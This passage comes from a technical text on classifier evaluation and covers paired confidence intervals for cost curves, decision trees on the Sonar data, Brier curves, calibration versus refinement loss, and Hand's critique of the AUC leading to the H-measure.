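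In their first illustration, two classifiers have intervals that overlap at every skew, yet the paired interval for their difference in cost excludes zero at every skew. When they make the classifiers agree on fewer cases without changing either cost line, the paired interval widens to include zero. A graph of the two separate cost lines looks the same in both situations.

In a third illustration, the difference is significant only above a skew of 0.7, so significance can depend on the operating condition. The same happens with B and C if they are two thresholds on one score. B has a significantly lower expected cost below a skew of about 0.58, and C does above about 0.77. With five negatives per positive, the fraud manager can choose B with some confidence if a miss costs less than seven false alarms, and C if it costs more than about seventeen. The earlier calculation put the switch at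 ten, but 600 cases are too few to locate it that precisely. Between seven and seventeen, the manager may as well decide on other grounds, such as how many analysts are available.

### Formulas instead of resampling

Resampling turns out to be unnecessary for a fixed threshold. Dugas and Gadoury (2008), in *Pointwise Exact Bootstrap Distributions of Cost Curves*, derived the mean and variance that the bootstrap would reach after infinitely many samples, and fitted a normal distribution to them. For one classifier the variance is σ²(z) above. (Their printed version leaves out the division by class size, which anyone programming it has to restore.)

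For two classifiers, only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference, because shared errors cancel. Let u be the share of positives that only the first classifier flags and v the share that only the second flags, and let s and t be the same shares for the negatives. The variance of the difference in cost is then

z²·[u + v − (u − v)²]/m + (1 − z)²·[s + t − (s − t)²]/n.

If B and C are two thresholds on one score, C flags every case that B flags, plus another 15% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. At a skew of 5/6 this gives a standard deviation of 0.030, and multiplying that by 1.645 gives the 0.049 quoted above.

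Dugas and Gadoury checked the intervals by simulation. They drew scores for positives and negatives from two normal distributions, 1,000 cases of each, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how often a 90% interval contained the true cost. The intervals were accurate for middling skews but not for skews near 0 and 1. The range of skews with accurate intervals widened when the two classes were easier to separate and when the samples were larger. With a sample size of 25, the intervals were accurate only over a very narrow range.

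The breakdown at the ends occurs because the best threshold at extreme skews is often beyond every score in the sample. The sample then contains no errors of one kind, and the formula gives a variance of zero or close to it. Suppose a classifier catches all 20 positives in a test set. Every bootstrap sample will also show no misses, so the interval at a skew of 1 will have no width. Yet a classifier that misses 14% of positives has about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. An interval that shrinks to nothing at the edge of a cost graph can therefore understate the uncertainty, and users with very rare positives or very expensive misses often have to look at the edges. Dugas and Gadoury (2010), in *Pointwise exact bootstrap distributions of ROC curves*, applied the same approach to ROC curves and could avoid the typical collapse at the extremes.

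Their 2008 paper also covers samples in which the class mix varies, which they call full sampling. This adds uncertainty about the mix and assumes that the mix in use will vary around that of the test set. For B in the fraud condition where a miss costs 25, the standard deviation is 18% of the expected cost with full sampling and 17% with fixed class sizes, so the choice matters little there. In the simulations, the two methods did equally well for differences between classifiers. Fixed class sizes suit a cost graph better, because the graph is meant to leave the class mix open.

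### Decision trees on the sonar data

The Sonar dataset has 208 cases (111 mines and 97 rocks), each with 60 measurements. C4.5 is designed for accuracy, so researchers often change the training data to make it take costs into account. They can undersample, which deletes some cases of the class that is less costly to misclassify, or oversample, which duplicates cases of the other class.

Neither method gave trees worth using at the published cost ratios of 5 and 10. On this dataset, these ratios correspond to skews of 0.85 and 0.92 if missing a mine is the more expensive error, and 0.19 and 0.10 if a false alarm is. The limits of the operating ranges vary between sets of trees, though. Another set of undersampled C4.5 trees on the same data, also in *Cost Curves*, has a range of 0.17 to 0.84 instead of 0.25 to 0.82, which would barely include a skew of 0.19.

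In *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, Drummond and Holte traced the difference between undersampling and oversampling to the way C4.5 stops growing and prunes its trees. On Sonar, oversampling produced nearly the same tree whatever the training mix, and its cost curve was almost a straight line. Duplicated cases make a branch look well supported, so C4.5 is less likely to prune it. Deleting cases stops many branches from growing, so undersampled trees vary more and suit a wider range of conditions. On the Japanese credit data, oversampling had some effect, but most of it disappeared when Drummond and Holte switched off pruning and allowed leaves with a single case. Oversampling at best equalled undersampling, and it takes more computing time.

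Drummond and Holte recommend including the lowest-cost trivial classifier in every comparison, because it can outperform trained classifiers even at modest cost ratios. On a breast cancer dataset with 201 patients without a recurrence and 85 with one, C4.5 was only marginally better than the trivial classifier even at the dataset's own class mix. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, they argue that better algorithms won't solve this problem. When the data are normally distributed, the fraction of the trivial classifier's cost that even the best possible classifier saves shrinks toward zero as the imbalance grows.

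The comparison of splitting criteria, whose cost curves separated so cleanly on Sonar, comes from Drummond and Holte, in *Exploiting the Cost (In)sensitivity of Decision Tree Splitting Criteria*. A criterion scores each possible split by how mixed the classes are on either side. If a and b are the shares of positives and negatives on one side, the accuracy criterion uses min(a, b), Gini uses 2ab, entropy uses −a·log a − b·log b, and DKM uses 2√(ab). DKM ignores the class prior completely. By Bayes' rule, the contribution of the left side is proportional to

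√(p(+)·p(−)) · √(P(left | +)·P(left | −)),

where P(left | +) is the share of positives that go left. The first factor is the same for every split, so changing the priors, or equivalently the costs, never changes which split is best.

DKM's insensitivity to cost was a handicap on an artificial problem with one normally distributed measurement, but usually not on real data. On the artificial problem, the accuracy criterion found the best split at every cost ratio and had an expected cost up to 20% lower than DKM's. Drummond and Holte then ran four versions of C4.5 on six real datasets at twelve cost ratios from 1:60 to 60:1, repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times for each. DKM did worse on the appendicitis data, about the same on two datasets, and better on the remaining three, including Sonar. On Sonar, the less sensitive a criterion was to cost, the better it performed. The trees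 still responded to costs through pruning, but the benefit was limited. For each criterion on Sonar, a single classifier with equal FP and FN had a cost within 20% of the whole curve, and usually much closer.

These curves have no confidence intervals. Repeating the cross-validation reduces the variation due to how the data are split, but not the uncertainty from having only 208 cases. On a test set of this size, the estimated expected cost of a classifier that gets a quarter of each class wrong has a standard deviation of about 0.03 at a skew of 0.5. DKM's lead over the accuracy criterion may well be real, but its small lead over entropy in the middle of the graph could easily be chance, and we would need a paired test to find out.

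### Curves chosen on the test data

The intervals and tests so far apply to classifiers chosen before anyone looked at the test results. But the test results determine which classifier the lower envelope uses at each skew, so the envelope will tend to include classifiers that did well on that test set by chance.

Suppose ten classifiers all have B's true error rates, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 positives and 500 negatives. At a skew of 5/6, each has a true cost of 0.200, and its measured cost has a standard deviation of 0.033. The lowest of the ten measured costs will be about 0.148 on average, about a quarter below the true cost. Classifiers tested on the same cases make many of the same errors, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

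Drummond and Holte therefore say that an envelope built in this way needs to be tested again on fresh data. The test cases have in effect become training data for the hybrid classifier, even if none of the individual models saw them. A rule that doesn't use the test results avoids this bias, for example choosing the tree whose training mix matches the operating condition, or taking a threshold from the predicted probabilities, but it may choose badly. The Sonar operating ranges come from envelopes of this kind, so they have the same problem. If anything, they are too wide, which strengthens the case against testing at ratios of 5 and 10.

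Drawing a new envelope for each bootstrap sample doesn't solve the problem. Dugas and Gadoury point out that this assumes a user who sees the test cases before setting the threshold, which nobody can do in practice. They suggest splitting the data into three parts, for training, choosing thresholds and measuring cost. Their simulations used the theoretically best thresholds, as if the data for choosing them were unlimited. Once the threshold choices are fixed, the envelope is made up of segments of ordinary cost lines, and the earlier intervals and paired tests apply to each segment.

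If data are too scarce for a third part, one can try to estimate the bias instead. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) addresses a related problem, choosing the best of several models by how well they rank patients. The usual correction treats the winner as the only candidate, and the resulting intervals contain the true value too rarely. The paper's bootstrap repeats the choice in every resample. The same approach should work for an envelope. At each skew, one would choose the classifier with the lowest cost on the resampled cases and calculate its cost on the original cases. The average difference between the two costs, taken over all resamples, estimates the bias.

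Uncertainty also makes it less safe to discard every classifier below the hull. D's TP is 0.02 below the segment from A to B, but with 100 positives the standard deviation of that TP is 0.05. At a skew of 1/3, D's cost is only 0.007 higher than that of A and B, and the standard deviation of its cost is about 0.02, so D could easily belong on the hull. The proof that D is never optimal holds for the true rates, so a team working from estimates would do better to keep models slightly below the hull until it has more data.

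Taking the hull is better justified for the ROC curve of a single score. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) assumes that a higher score always means a higher likelihood of being positive, so the true ROC curve is concave. The hull of the measured curve is then the maximum likelihood estimate, the curve under which the observed data are most probable. The area under the hull also varies less from sample to sample than the area under the raw curve. Because the assumption concerns the thresholds of a single score, it does not justify a hull drawn over the best of several hundred models.

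## Brier curves and the choice of decision threshold

The lower envelope shows the cost only for a user who sets the best threshold at every operating condition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider this assumption too optimistic. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes the same criticism, arguing that nobody can know the best thresholds in practice.

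Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also object that the envelope ignores the size of the scores. Like the ROC curve, it depends only on their order, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. But someone who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of fraud will act very differently when that score becomes 0.45.

The fraud example shows how much this can matter. Suppose A, B and C are three thresholds on one score, which takes only four values. The developers trained the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate accounts, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on data with that mix. In use, there are five legitimate accounts for every fraudulent one.

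| Group of cases | Share of all positives | Share of all negatives | Score | Actual proportion of fraud in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A, B and C | 50% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Flagged by B and C | 30% | 15% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Flagged by C only | 15% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Flagged by none | 5% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If the two errors cost the same, a manager who trusts the scores flags every case scored 0.5 or above. This rule is classifier B, which costs 0.200, while A would cost 0.125 and flagging nothing would cost 0.167. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the manager should flag any case with at least a 1 in 26 chance of fraud. Every score is above that, so the manager flags everything, at a cost of 0.833 instead of C's 0.625. The lower envelope for this model still passes through the costs of A and C, which the manager does not achieve.

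### The optimal and the probabilistic method

A threshold choice method is a rule that turns an operating condition into a threshold on the score. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) argue in *Threshold Choice Methods* that a scoring model has no expected loss until someone specifies such a rule. The *optimal* method picks the threshold with the lowest loss at the given condition, and its curve is the lower envelope. The *probabilistic* method, which later papers call score-driven, treats the score as a probability and classifies a case as positive when its predicted probability of being positive is at least 1 − c, where c is the cost proportion.

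The reason for 1 − c is a comparison of two expected costs. Take a case that has probability p of being positive. Leaving it alone costs c·p on average, and flagging it costs (1 − c)·(1 − p). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − c)·(1 − p) ≤ c·p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Thompson and Brier's rule for protecting against bad weather, because 1 − c is their cost-loss ratio C/L. The probabilistic method is therefore optimal for calibrated scores, and the two methods then have the same loss at every operating condition. Their losses differ only when the scores are miscalibrated, as the fraud scores are for the population in which the manager uses them.

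### The Brier curve

A Brier curve plots the loss under the probabilistic method against the operating condition. With cost proportion on the horizontal axis, its height is

2{c·p(+)·FN + (1 − c)·p(−)·FP},

where FN and FP are the error rates at the threshold 1 − c. The formula is the loss by cost proportion from earlier, but the threshold now moves with c.

As c rises from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from 1 to 0. While it is between two adjacent scores, no decision changes, so the loss follows the cost line of one fixed classifier. When the threshold reaches a score, the cases with that score become flagged and the loss moves to another cost line, usually at a different height, so the curve jumps. Among n cases, each newly flagged positive lowers the loss by 2c/n, and each newly flagged negative raises it by 2(1 − c)/n.

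The lower envelope has no jumps, because it changes from one cost line to another only where they cross. The Brier curve can't go below the envelope, because at every c the curve lies on one of the cost lines and the envelope lies on the lowest.

### Why the area is the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 to check weather forecasts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that it equals the area under the Brier curve over cost proportions. They integrate by parts over the score distributions, but one can also prove the result one case at a time.

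Take a positive case with predicted probability s. The user misses it as long as s is below 1 − c, which means for every c below 1 − s. While the user misses it, it adds 2c to the total loss, so over the whole axis it contributes

∫ 2c dc from 0 to 1 − s = (1 − s)².

A negative case with probability s is a false alarm for every c from 1 − s upwards, and it adds 2(1 − c) there. It contributes

∫ 2(1 − c) dc from 1 − s to 1 = s².

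If every cost proportion is equally likely and the user takes the predicted probabilities at face value when setting the threshold, the expected loss on each case is the squared error of its prediction. The Brier score is the mean of these squared errors, so it equals the user's average loss.

According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, Murphy found a similar relation in meteorology in 1966, between the Brier score and a forecast user's expected utility, with a different constant because protection costs money whether or not the weather turns bad. Some definitions, such as the one in *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), leave out the factor of 2, so the Brier score is twice the area under the curve.

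When the horizontal axis is skew z, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set the threshold to match z instead of c, so the user flags cases that score 1 − z or above. The curve's height is z·FN + (1 − z)·FP. The same integrals, without the factor of 2, give half the average squared error in each class, so the area under the curve is the mean of the two class-wise Brier scores and does not depend on the class mix of the test set.

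*Calibrating sufficiently* points out that this is the ordinary Brier curve for a population with half its cases positive. The threshold 1 − z is therefore right for scores calibrated on balanced classes, like the fraud scores. With equal costs, the skew is 1/6 and the threshold is 0.83, which correctly selects A. When a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the skew is 5/6 and the threshold is 0.17, which correctly selects C. But the skew rule gives the wrong threshold for scores already calibrated to a population with 10% positives. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the skew is 0.5, so the rule sets the threshold at 0.5 when it should be 1 − c, or 0.10.

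### Fifteen cases worked through

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the curve with the 15 cases from the earlier discussion of swapped labels. Converted to probabilities of being positive, the scores of the 11 positives are 0.95, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.80, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and those of the four negatives are 0.85, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

The biggest jump is at c = 0.7, where the threshold reaches 0.30 and the user starts to flag two more positives and one more negative, which lowers the loss from 0.413 to 0.267. The Brier curve peaks at 0.433, just below c = 0.45, while the lower envelope peaks at 0.233, at c = 0.25. The two curves differ by less than 0.01 below c = 0.15 and above c = 0.90. Everywhere between, a user who trusts the scores has a noticeably higher loss than the envelope.

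The Brier score of these cases is 0.266 and the area under the envelope is 0.140. Halving every score would raise the Brier score to 0.414 and leave the area under the envelope unchanged.

The loss can also be averaged over only part of the axis, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe as a partial Brier score. If a user is sure that a miss costs at least as much as a false alarm, only the half above c = 0.5 matters. The average loss over that half is 0.256, compared with 0.100 for the envelope.

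The curve also shows which scores to change. The loss is high from c = 0.6 to c = 0.7 because three cases, two of them positive, have scores of only 0.30. Raising those scores to 0.40 would lower the curve in that range and reduce the Brier score to 0.253.

### Refinement loss and calibration loss

The area under the Brier curve is the sum of the refinement loss, which is the area under the lower envelope, and the calibration loss, which is the area between the two curves. For the 15 cases, the refinement loss is 0.140 and the calibration loss is 0.125. Nearly half of the Brier score therefore comes from miscalibrated scores, and the rest comes from positives and negatives that the model's ranking fails to separate.

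A calibrated forecast can still be poor. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain each day is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing. The calibration loss is zero, and the refinement loss is 0.25.

To see why the envelope's area measures refinement, suppose that a share q of the cases in a group is positive and that the model gives every case in the group the score q. By the area theorem, the positives contribute q·(1 − q)² per case in the group and the negatives contribute (1 − q)·q², for a total of q·(1 − q). This total is largest when the classes are evenly mixed and zero when the group has only one class. Averaging it over groups gives the refinement loss, provided that the groups are those that form the segments of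 the ROC convex hull.

### The hull as recalibration

Each segment of the hull represents a group of cases with neighbouring scores. For the 15 cases there are five segments:

| Original scores | Positives | Negatives | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 to 0.85 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If each score is replaced by the share of positives in its group, the probabilistic rule flags a group when that share is at least 1 − c. This minimizes cost, because flagging a group saves c for each positive and adds 1 − c for each negative. The rule therefore moves from one corner of the hull to the next at c = 1/7, 1/4 and 1/2, which are the corners of the lower envelope. The new Brier curve is the envelope, and the new Brier score is 0.140.

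Statisticians call this replacement isotonic regression. It finds the scores with the smallest squared error among those that never reverse the original order, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes them. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that this recalibration is equivalent to taking the ROC convex hull, and Berta and colleagues later proved this formally.

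The split into calibration and refinement loss depends on the requirement to keep the scores in order. Grouping the 15 cases by identical scores instead gives a refinement loss of only 0.078, because most groups then contain a single case and contribute no refinement loss. Achieving 0.078 would require giving the negative at 0.85 a probability of 0 and its neighbours at 0.84 and 0.95 a probability of 1, a pattern unlikely to hold on new data.

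*Calibrating sufficiently* compares the Brier curves of a classifier, its calibrated version, and the true probability given all available features. At every cost proportion, the calibrated version is at least as good as the original, and the true probability is at least as good as both. Recalibration can close the gap between the original and the calibrated version, but closing the remaining gap to the true probability requires a better model.

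### The threshold method can change the winner

In another small example, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare three models, here called P, Q and R, on six positives and four negatives. The models' Brier scores are 0.244, 0.240 and 0.558. If users set thresholds by the predicted probabilities, R is worse than both P and Q at every cost proportion, so it can be discarded. On the lower envelopes, R beats P over one small range and Q over another, and it can be discarded only because at least one of P and Q does as well as R or better at every cost proportion.

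The ranking of P and Q also depends on how the threshold is chosen. At c = 0.45, P has the lower loss under the probabilistic method (0.36 against 0.38), but Q has the lower loss when each uses its best threshold (0.22 against 0.27). At this cost proportion, a team that plans to use the probabilities without recalibrating them should choose P, and one that expects to recalibrate should prefer Q, though ten cases are weak evidence.

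One can also combine the two models. Choosing between P and Q at random for each case averages their Brier curves, and so their Brier scores, which gives 0.242. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives 0.231, which is better than either model alone. Averaging the probabilities never gives a worse Brier score than choosing at random, because squared error is convex. A third option is to use P at the cost proportions where its Brier curve is lower and Q elsewhere, but these ranges are chosen on the test data, so the result has the same selection bias as any hybrid.

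### Trees on credit data

For a more realistic test, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trained two decision trees on half of a credit rating dataset and tested them on the other half. They used J48, Weka's version of C4.5. One tree had the default settings, which include pruning. The other was unpruned but used the Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf. A leaf with five positives and no negatives then estimates a 6/7 probability of the positive class instead of 1.

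| | AUC, training | AUC, test | Brier score, training | Brier score, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.068 | 0.126 |
| Unpruned, with Laplace correction | 0.985 | 0.893 | 0.042 | 0.126 |

The unpruned tree looks much better on the training data, but its Brier score triples on the test data, where it matches the pruned tree's. The unpruned tree's small lead in area under the ROC curve (AUC), 0.893 against 0.887, could easily come from the one random split.

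The Brier curves show that, on the training data, the Laplace correction raises the unpruned tree's loss at extreme cost proportions, because no leaf can predict 0 or 1 any more. The correction deliberately gives up some training performance in the hope of better results on new cases. On the test data, the probabilities are well calibrated at high cost proportions, where misses are expensive, and badly calibrated at low ones. A lender could therefore use the scores as they are if misses are the more expensive error, but should recalibrate them first if false alarms are.

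### Naive Bayes on the sonar data

Drummond and Holte plotted this kind of curve before it was called a Brier curve. They ran naive Bayes on the Sonar dataset and set its threshold to match the skew. The cost was clearly above the lower envelope except in a narrow range of skews around 0.45. Below a skew of 0.2 and above 0.7, it was considerably higher than that of the trivial classifiers.

The likely cause is overconfidence. Naive Bayes treats the 60 sonar measurements as independent within each class, but neighbouring measurements tend to move together, so the model counts much the same evidence several times and pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. At a skew close to 0, false alarms account for nearly all of the cost, and the user flags only cases with a score close to 1. An overconfident model gives such scores to many negatives. The always-negative rule has almost no cost there,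 so even a few false alarms make the model worse than that rule.

Drummond and Holte concluded that one should not match the threshold to the condition by default, even though many studies of cost-sensitive learning do something similar, for example by training and testing with the same cost matrix. They preferred to choose the threshold that performs best at each condition, which produces the envelope. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from a similar gap between the two curves but argue for showing the upper one, the Brier curve, since many users do set thresholds by the probabilities. Both positions are reasonable, because the Brier curve gives the cost for someone who uses the scores as they are today, while the envelope gives a limit on what recalibration could achieve.

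### How far recalibration can go

One argument for the envelope is that miscalibration is easy to repair, so a model should be judged by its ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found some evidence for this on a dataset of votes in the US Congress. Naive Bayes ranked the cases well, but poor calibration added a lot to its loss at cost proportions below 0.5. Isotonic regression on the training data moved its Brier curve much closer to the envelope, but the correction failed at cost proportions between 0.2 and 0.4, where the slope of the ROC curve changes abruptly.

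The potential gain can be large enough to reverse a comparison. *Threshold Choice Methods* includes a naive Bayes model and a decision tree, evaluated on the same test set:

| | AUC | Brier score | Area under the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.095 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.209 |

Without recalibration, the tree gives better probabilities than naive Bayes. With perfect recalibration, naive Bayes would have less than half the tree's loss. Even the rate-driven method, which uses only the order of the scores, lowers the loss of naive Bayes to 0.188.

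However, 0.095 is an optimistic limit, because the hull was fitted to the test cases. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri give several reasons why it may not be achieved on new data. Cross-validation may produce a different threshold in each fold. Outliers can distort the hull even when the validation set is large. If the validation set is much smaller than the training set, the recalibrated probabilities can be worse than the original ones. They also cite evidence that isotonic regression overfits small samples more than Platt scaling does. Platt scaling fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores, so a few unusual cases affect it less.

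Isotonic regression overfits the 15 cases. It gives the top case a probability of 1 based on one positive. A user who believed that figure would flag every later case with a similar score, however high the cost of a false alarm.

The risk is smaller with plenty of data. Berta and colleagues recalibrated a logistic regression on two classes from a large dataset of forest types. Dividing the scores into fixed bins led to overfitting when the bins were too narrow, whereas isotonic regression stopped creating new groups when the loss on the test set was at its lowest. But they note that recalibration uses cases that could otherwise be used for training, which is a serious drawback when data are scarce, and that the method assumes later cases come from the same population.

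Correcting scores sometimes requires no new labelled cases. The fraud scores are wrong only because the class mix has changed, so we can correct them by multiplying the odds for each score by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A score of 0.91 means odds of 10 to 1. With five negatives per positive, the odds become 2 to 1, or a score of 0.67, which is the actual proportion of positives in the first group. Correcting all four scores lowers the model's Brier score in this population from 0.145 to 0.094, the area under the envelope.

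If the manager didn't know the class mix, or if the scores were wrong in some other way, recalibration would require labelled cases from the current population. With 600 such cases, the manager could use the recalibrated score to place the switch from B to C only somewhere between a miss costing about 7 times as much as a false alarm and about 17 times as much, which is no more precise than the earlier paired test.

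Suppose a miss costs as much as 14 false alarms and the recalibrated scores put the switch at a cost ratio of 17. The manager would then use B, at a cost of 0.633 per case, although C would cost 0.533. With the original scores, the manager would have flagged every account, at a cost of 0.833.

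## Single-number summaries of performance over many conditions

A cost curve gives a separate answer for each operating condition, but people who compare dozens of models often want one number per model. One way to get it is to average the curve. The probability distribution over c behind Adams and Hand's LC index can also weight the losses themselves:

average loss = ∫ (loss at c) · w(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1,

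where w(c) is the weight on each cost proportion. The result depends on the weight and on the rule that sets the threshold at each c. Most disputes about single-number measures are about one of these two choices.

Drummond and Holte average over the skew z instead. If all skews are equally likely and the user always has the best threshold, the average is the area under the lower envelope. For the running example it adds up as follows:

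| Skew | Cheapest rule | Average cost in the range | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/11 | Always negative | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.004 |
| 1/11 to 1/3 | A | 0.145 | 0.242 | 0.035 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | B | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 2/3 to 10/11 | C | 0.145 | 0.242 | 0.035 |
| 10/11 to 1 | Always positive | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.004 |

The total area is 0.145. The two trivial classifiers alone give a triangular envelope with an area of 0.25, so adding A, B and C reduces the average expected cost by 42%.

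### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is used far more often than the area under a cost curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If A, B and C are three thresholds on one score, the areas under the four straight pieces of the ROC curve are 0.0125, 0.0975, 0.2625 and 0.4875, so the AUC is 0.86.

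Computing the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, costs or a class mix, so two researchers with the same data will get the same value. It is also popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, followed by the AUC, and the AUC was the most common at the health conference. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score or a similar measure.

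### Hand's objection

Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that the AUC is an incoherent measure of classification loss because it weights the costs differently for each classifier.

1. At cost proportion c, the user chooses the threshold T that minimises c·p(+)·FN + (1 − c)·p(−)·FP. At the minimum, a tiny change in T makes no difference to the loss. If f₊ and f₋ are the densities of the positives' and the negatives' scores, this means c·p(+)·f₊(T) = (1 − c)·p(−)·f₋(T).
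2. Solving for c gives c = p(−)·f₋(T) / (p(+)·f₊(T) + p(−)·f₋(T)), which is the probability that a case with score T is negative. Each threshold therefore matches one cost proportion, and the match depends on how the model distributes its scores.
3. Now average the loss over thresholds, weighting each by the density of cases that have that score, p(+)·f₊ + p(−)·f₋. The denominators cancel, and what remains is p(+)·p(−)·∫ (f₋·FN + f₊·FP) dT. Each of the two terms integrates to the probability that a random negative outranks a random positive, 1 − AUC.

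The average loss is 2·p(+)·p(−)·(1 − AUC) when the two error costs add up to 1. On the scale used here for loss by cost proportion, the costs add up to 2, so the average loss is twice as large and equals 1 − AUC when the classes are balanced.

The running example shows the hidden weights. With balanced classes, each group of cases that share a score corresponds to one segment of the hull, and so to the cost proportion at which the user starts to flag that group.

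| Group | Share of all cases | Cost proportion | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A, B and C | 27.5% | 1/11 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| Flagged by B and C | 22.5% | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Flagged by C only | 22.5% | 2/3 | 2 | 0.200 |
| Flagged by none | 27.5% | 10/11 | 10 | 0.091 |

Weighting the losses by the shares gives 0.14, which is 1 − 0.86, so 1 − AUC is a weighted average of the envelope at its four corners. The model's scores determine the location and weight of each corner.

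The weights change with the classifier, even when the job is the same. If B is the only trained classifier, half the weight falls where a miss costs a quarter as much as a false alarm, and half where it costs four times as much. For the classifier at (0, 0.59), considered earlier as a replacement for B, 29.5% of the weight falls where a miss costs nothing and 70.5% where it costs 2.4 times as much as a false alarm. Hand objects that the relative seriousness of the errors should depend on the problem, not on the classifier being tested. He likens using different weights for different classifiers to comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres.

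The distortion can change the ranking. B has a slightly higher AUC than the other classifier, but it also has a higher average loss when all cost proportions are equally likely, as the earlier comparison of their envelopes showed.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, restate the result in terms of class frequencies. The AUC of a calibrated model is its accuracy averaged over many class mixes, and the model's scores on balanced data determine how often each mix occurs. (Their printed theorem has an extra factor of ½, which would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.)

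### Replies that change the threshold rule

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but not the assumption that users always have the best threshold, which is also their objection to the lower envelope. They instead suppose that the user picks a case at random and takes its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. With all cost proportions equally likely, the expected loss is

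2·p(+)·p(−)·(1 − AUC) + (p(+)² + p(−)²)/2.

The loss falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the weight on costs is the same for every classifier. On a cost graph, this loss is the average of the cost lines at all thresholds, called the loss line. In the running example with balanced classes, the loss line is flat at 0.32.

This rebuttal is only partly satisfying. It shows that the AUC can be a coherent average loss, but for a user who ignores the costs when choosing a threshold. For such a user, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25 with balanced classes. A user with no model can do as well by flagging everything when c is above one half and nothing otherwise.

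In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analyse a more sensible user, who flags a share of cases equal to c and so flags more when misses are more expensive. The expected loss follows in a few lines. The share flagged is p(+)·TP + p(−)·FP = c, so p(+)·FN = p(+) − c + p(−)·FP. Substituting this into the loss by cost proportion gives

2{c·p(+)·FN + (1 − c)·p(−)·FP} = 2{c·p(+) − c² + p(−)·FP}.

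Averaged over c, the first two terms give p(+) − 2/3. The average of FP over all flagged shares is p(+)·(1 − AUC) + p(−)/2, because a share p(+) of the cases are positives and the rest are negatives. Collecting terms gives

expected loss = p(+)·p(−)·(1 − 2·AUC) + 1/3.

Again, no part of the weighting depends on the classifier. In the running example with balanced classes, the expected loss is 0.153, only slightly above the 0.145 for a user who always uses the best threshold. Achieving 0.153 requires choosing at random among tied cases to flag exactly the right share.

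The rule does much worse when positives are rare. With 10% positives, the same model has an expected loss of 0.269 and even a perfect ranking has 0.243, whereas flagging nothing has 0.100. At c = 0.5, for example, the user flags half of all cases although only a tenth are positive. The AUC is still a coherent measure of loss under this rule, but nobody should follow the rule when positives are this rare.

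Both theorems are correct, so the dispute is about how users make decisions. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, say that the objection applies when the decision on a case depends only on its own score and the threshold. Flagging a fixed share of cases breaks this condition, because whether a case is flagged depends on how the other cases score. Flores and colleagues make the same distinction between independent decisions and decisions that share a budget, and recommend the AUC only when decisions share a budget whose size varies.

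Hand's own paper gives an interpretation of the AUC that fits such a budget. If a clinic can follow up a certain share of people, and every share is equally likely, the average TP is p(+)/2 + p(−)·AUC, which is 0.824 for the running example with 10% positives. The AUC is therefore a reasonable summary for a team of analysts whose capacity keeps changing. Hand's objection still applies to a fraud manager who can investigate any account that is worth the cost, because that manager decides on each account independently.

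### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to keep the best threshold at each c but to use the same weight for all classifiers. A uniform weight would do this, but Hand finds it implausible that extreme cost ratios are as likely as moderate ones. He proposes the Beta(2,2) distribution, w(c) = 6c(1 − c), which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. The H-measure is then

H = 1 − L/L_max,

where L is the average loss with this weight and L_max is the same average for the better of the two trivial classifiers at each c:

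L_max = p(+)·∫ c·w(c) dc + p(−)·∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc,

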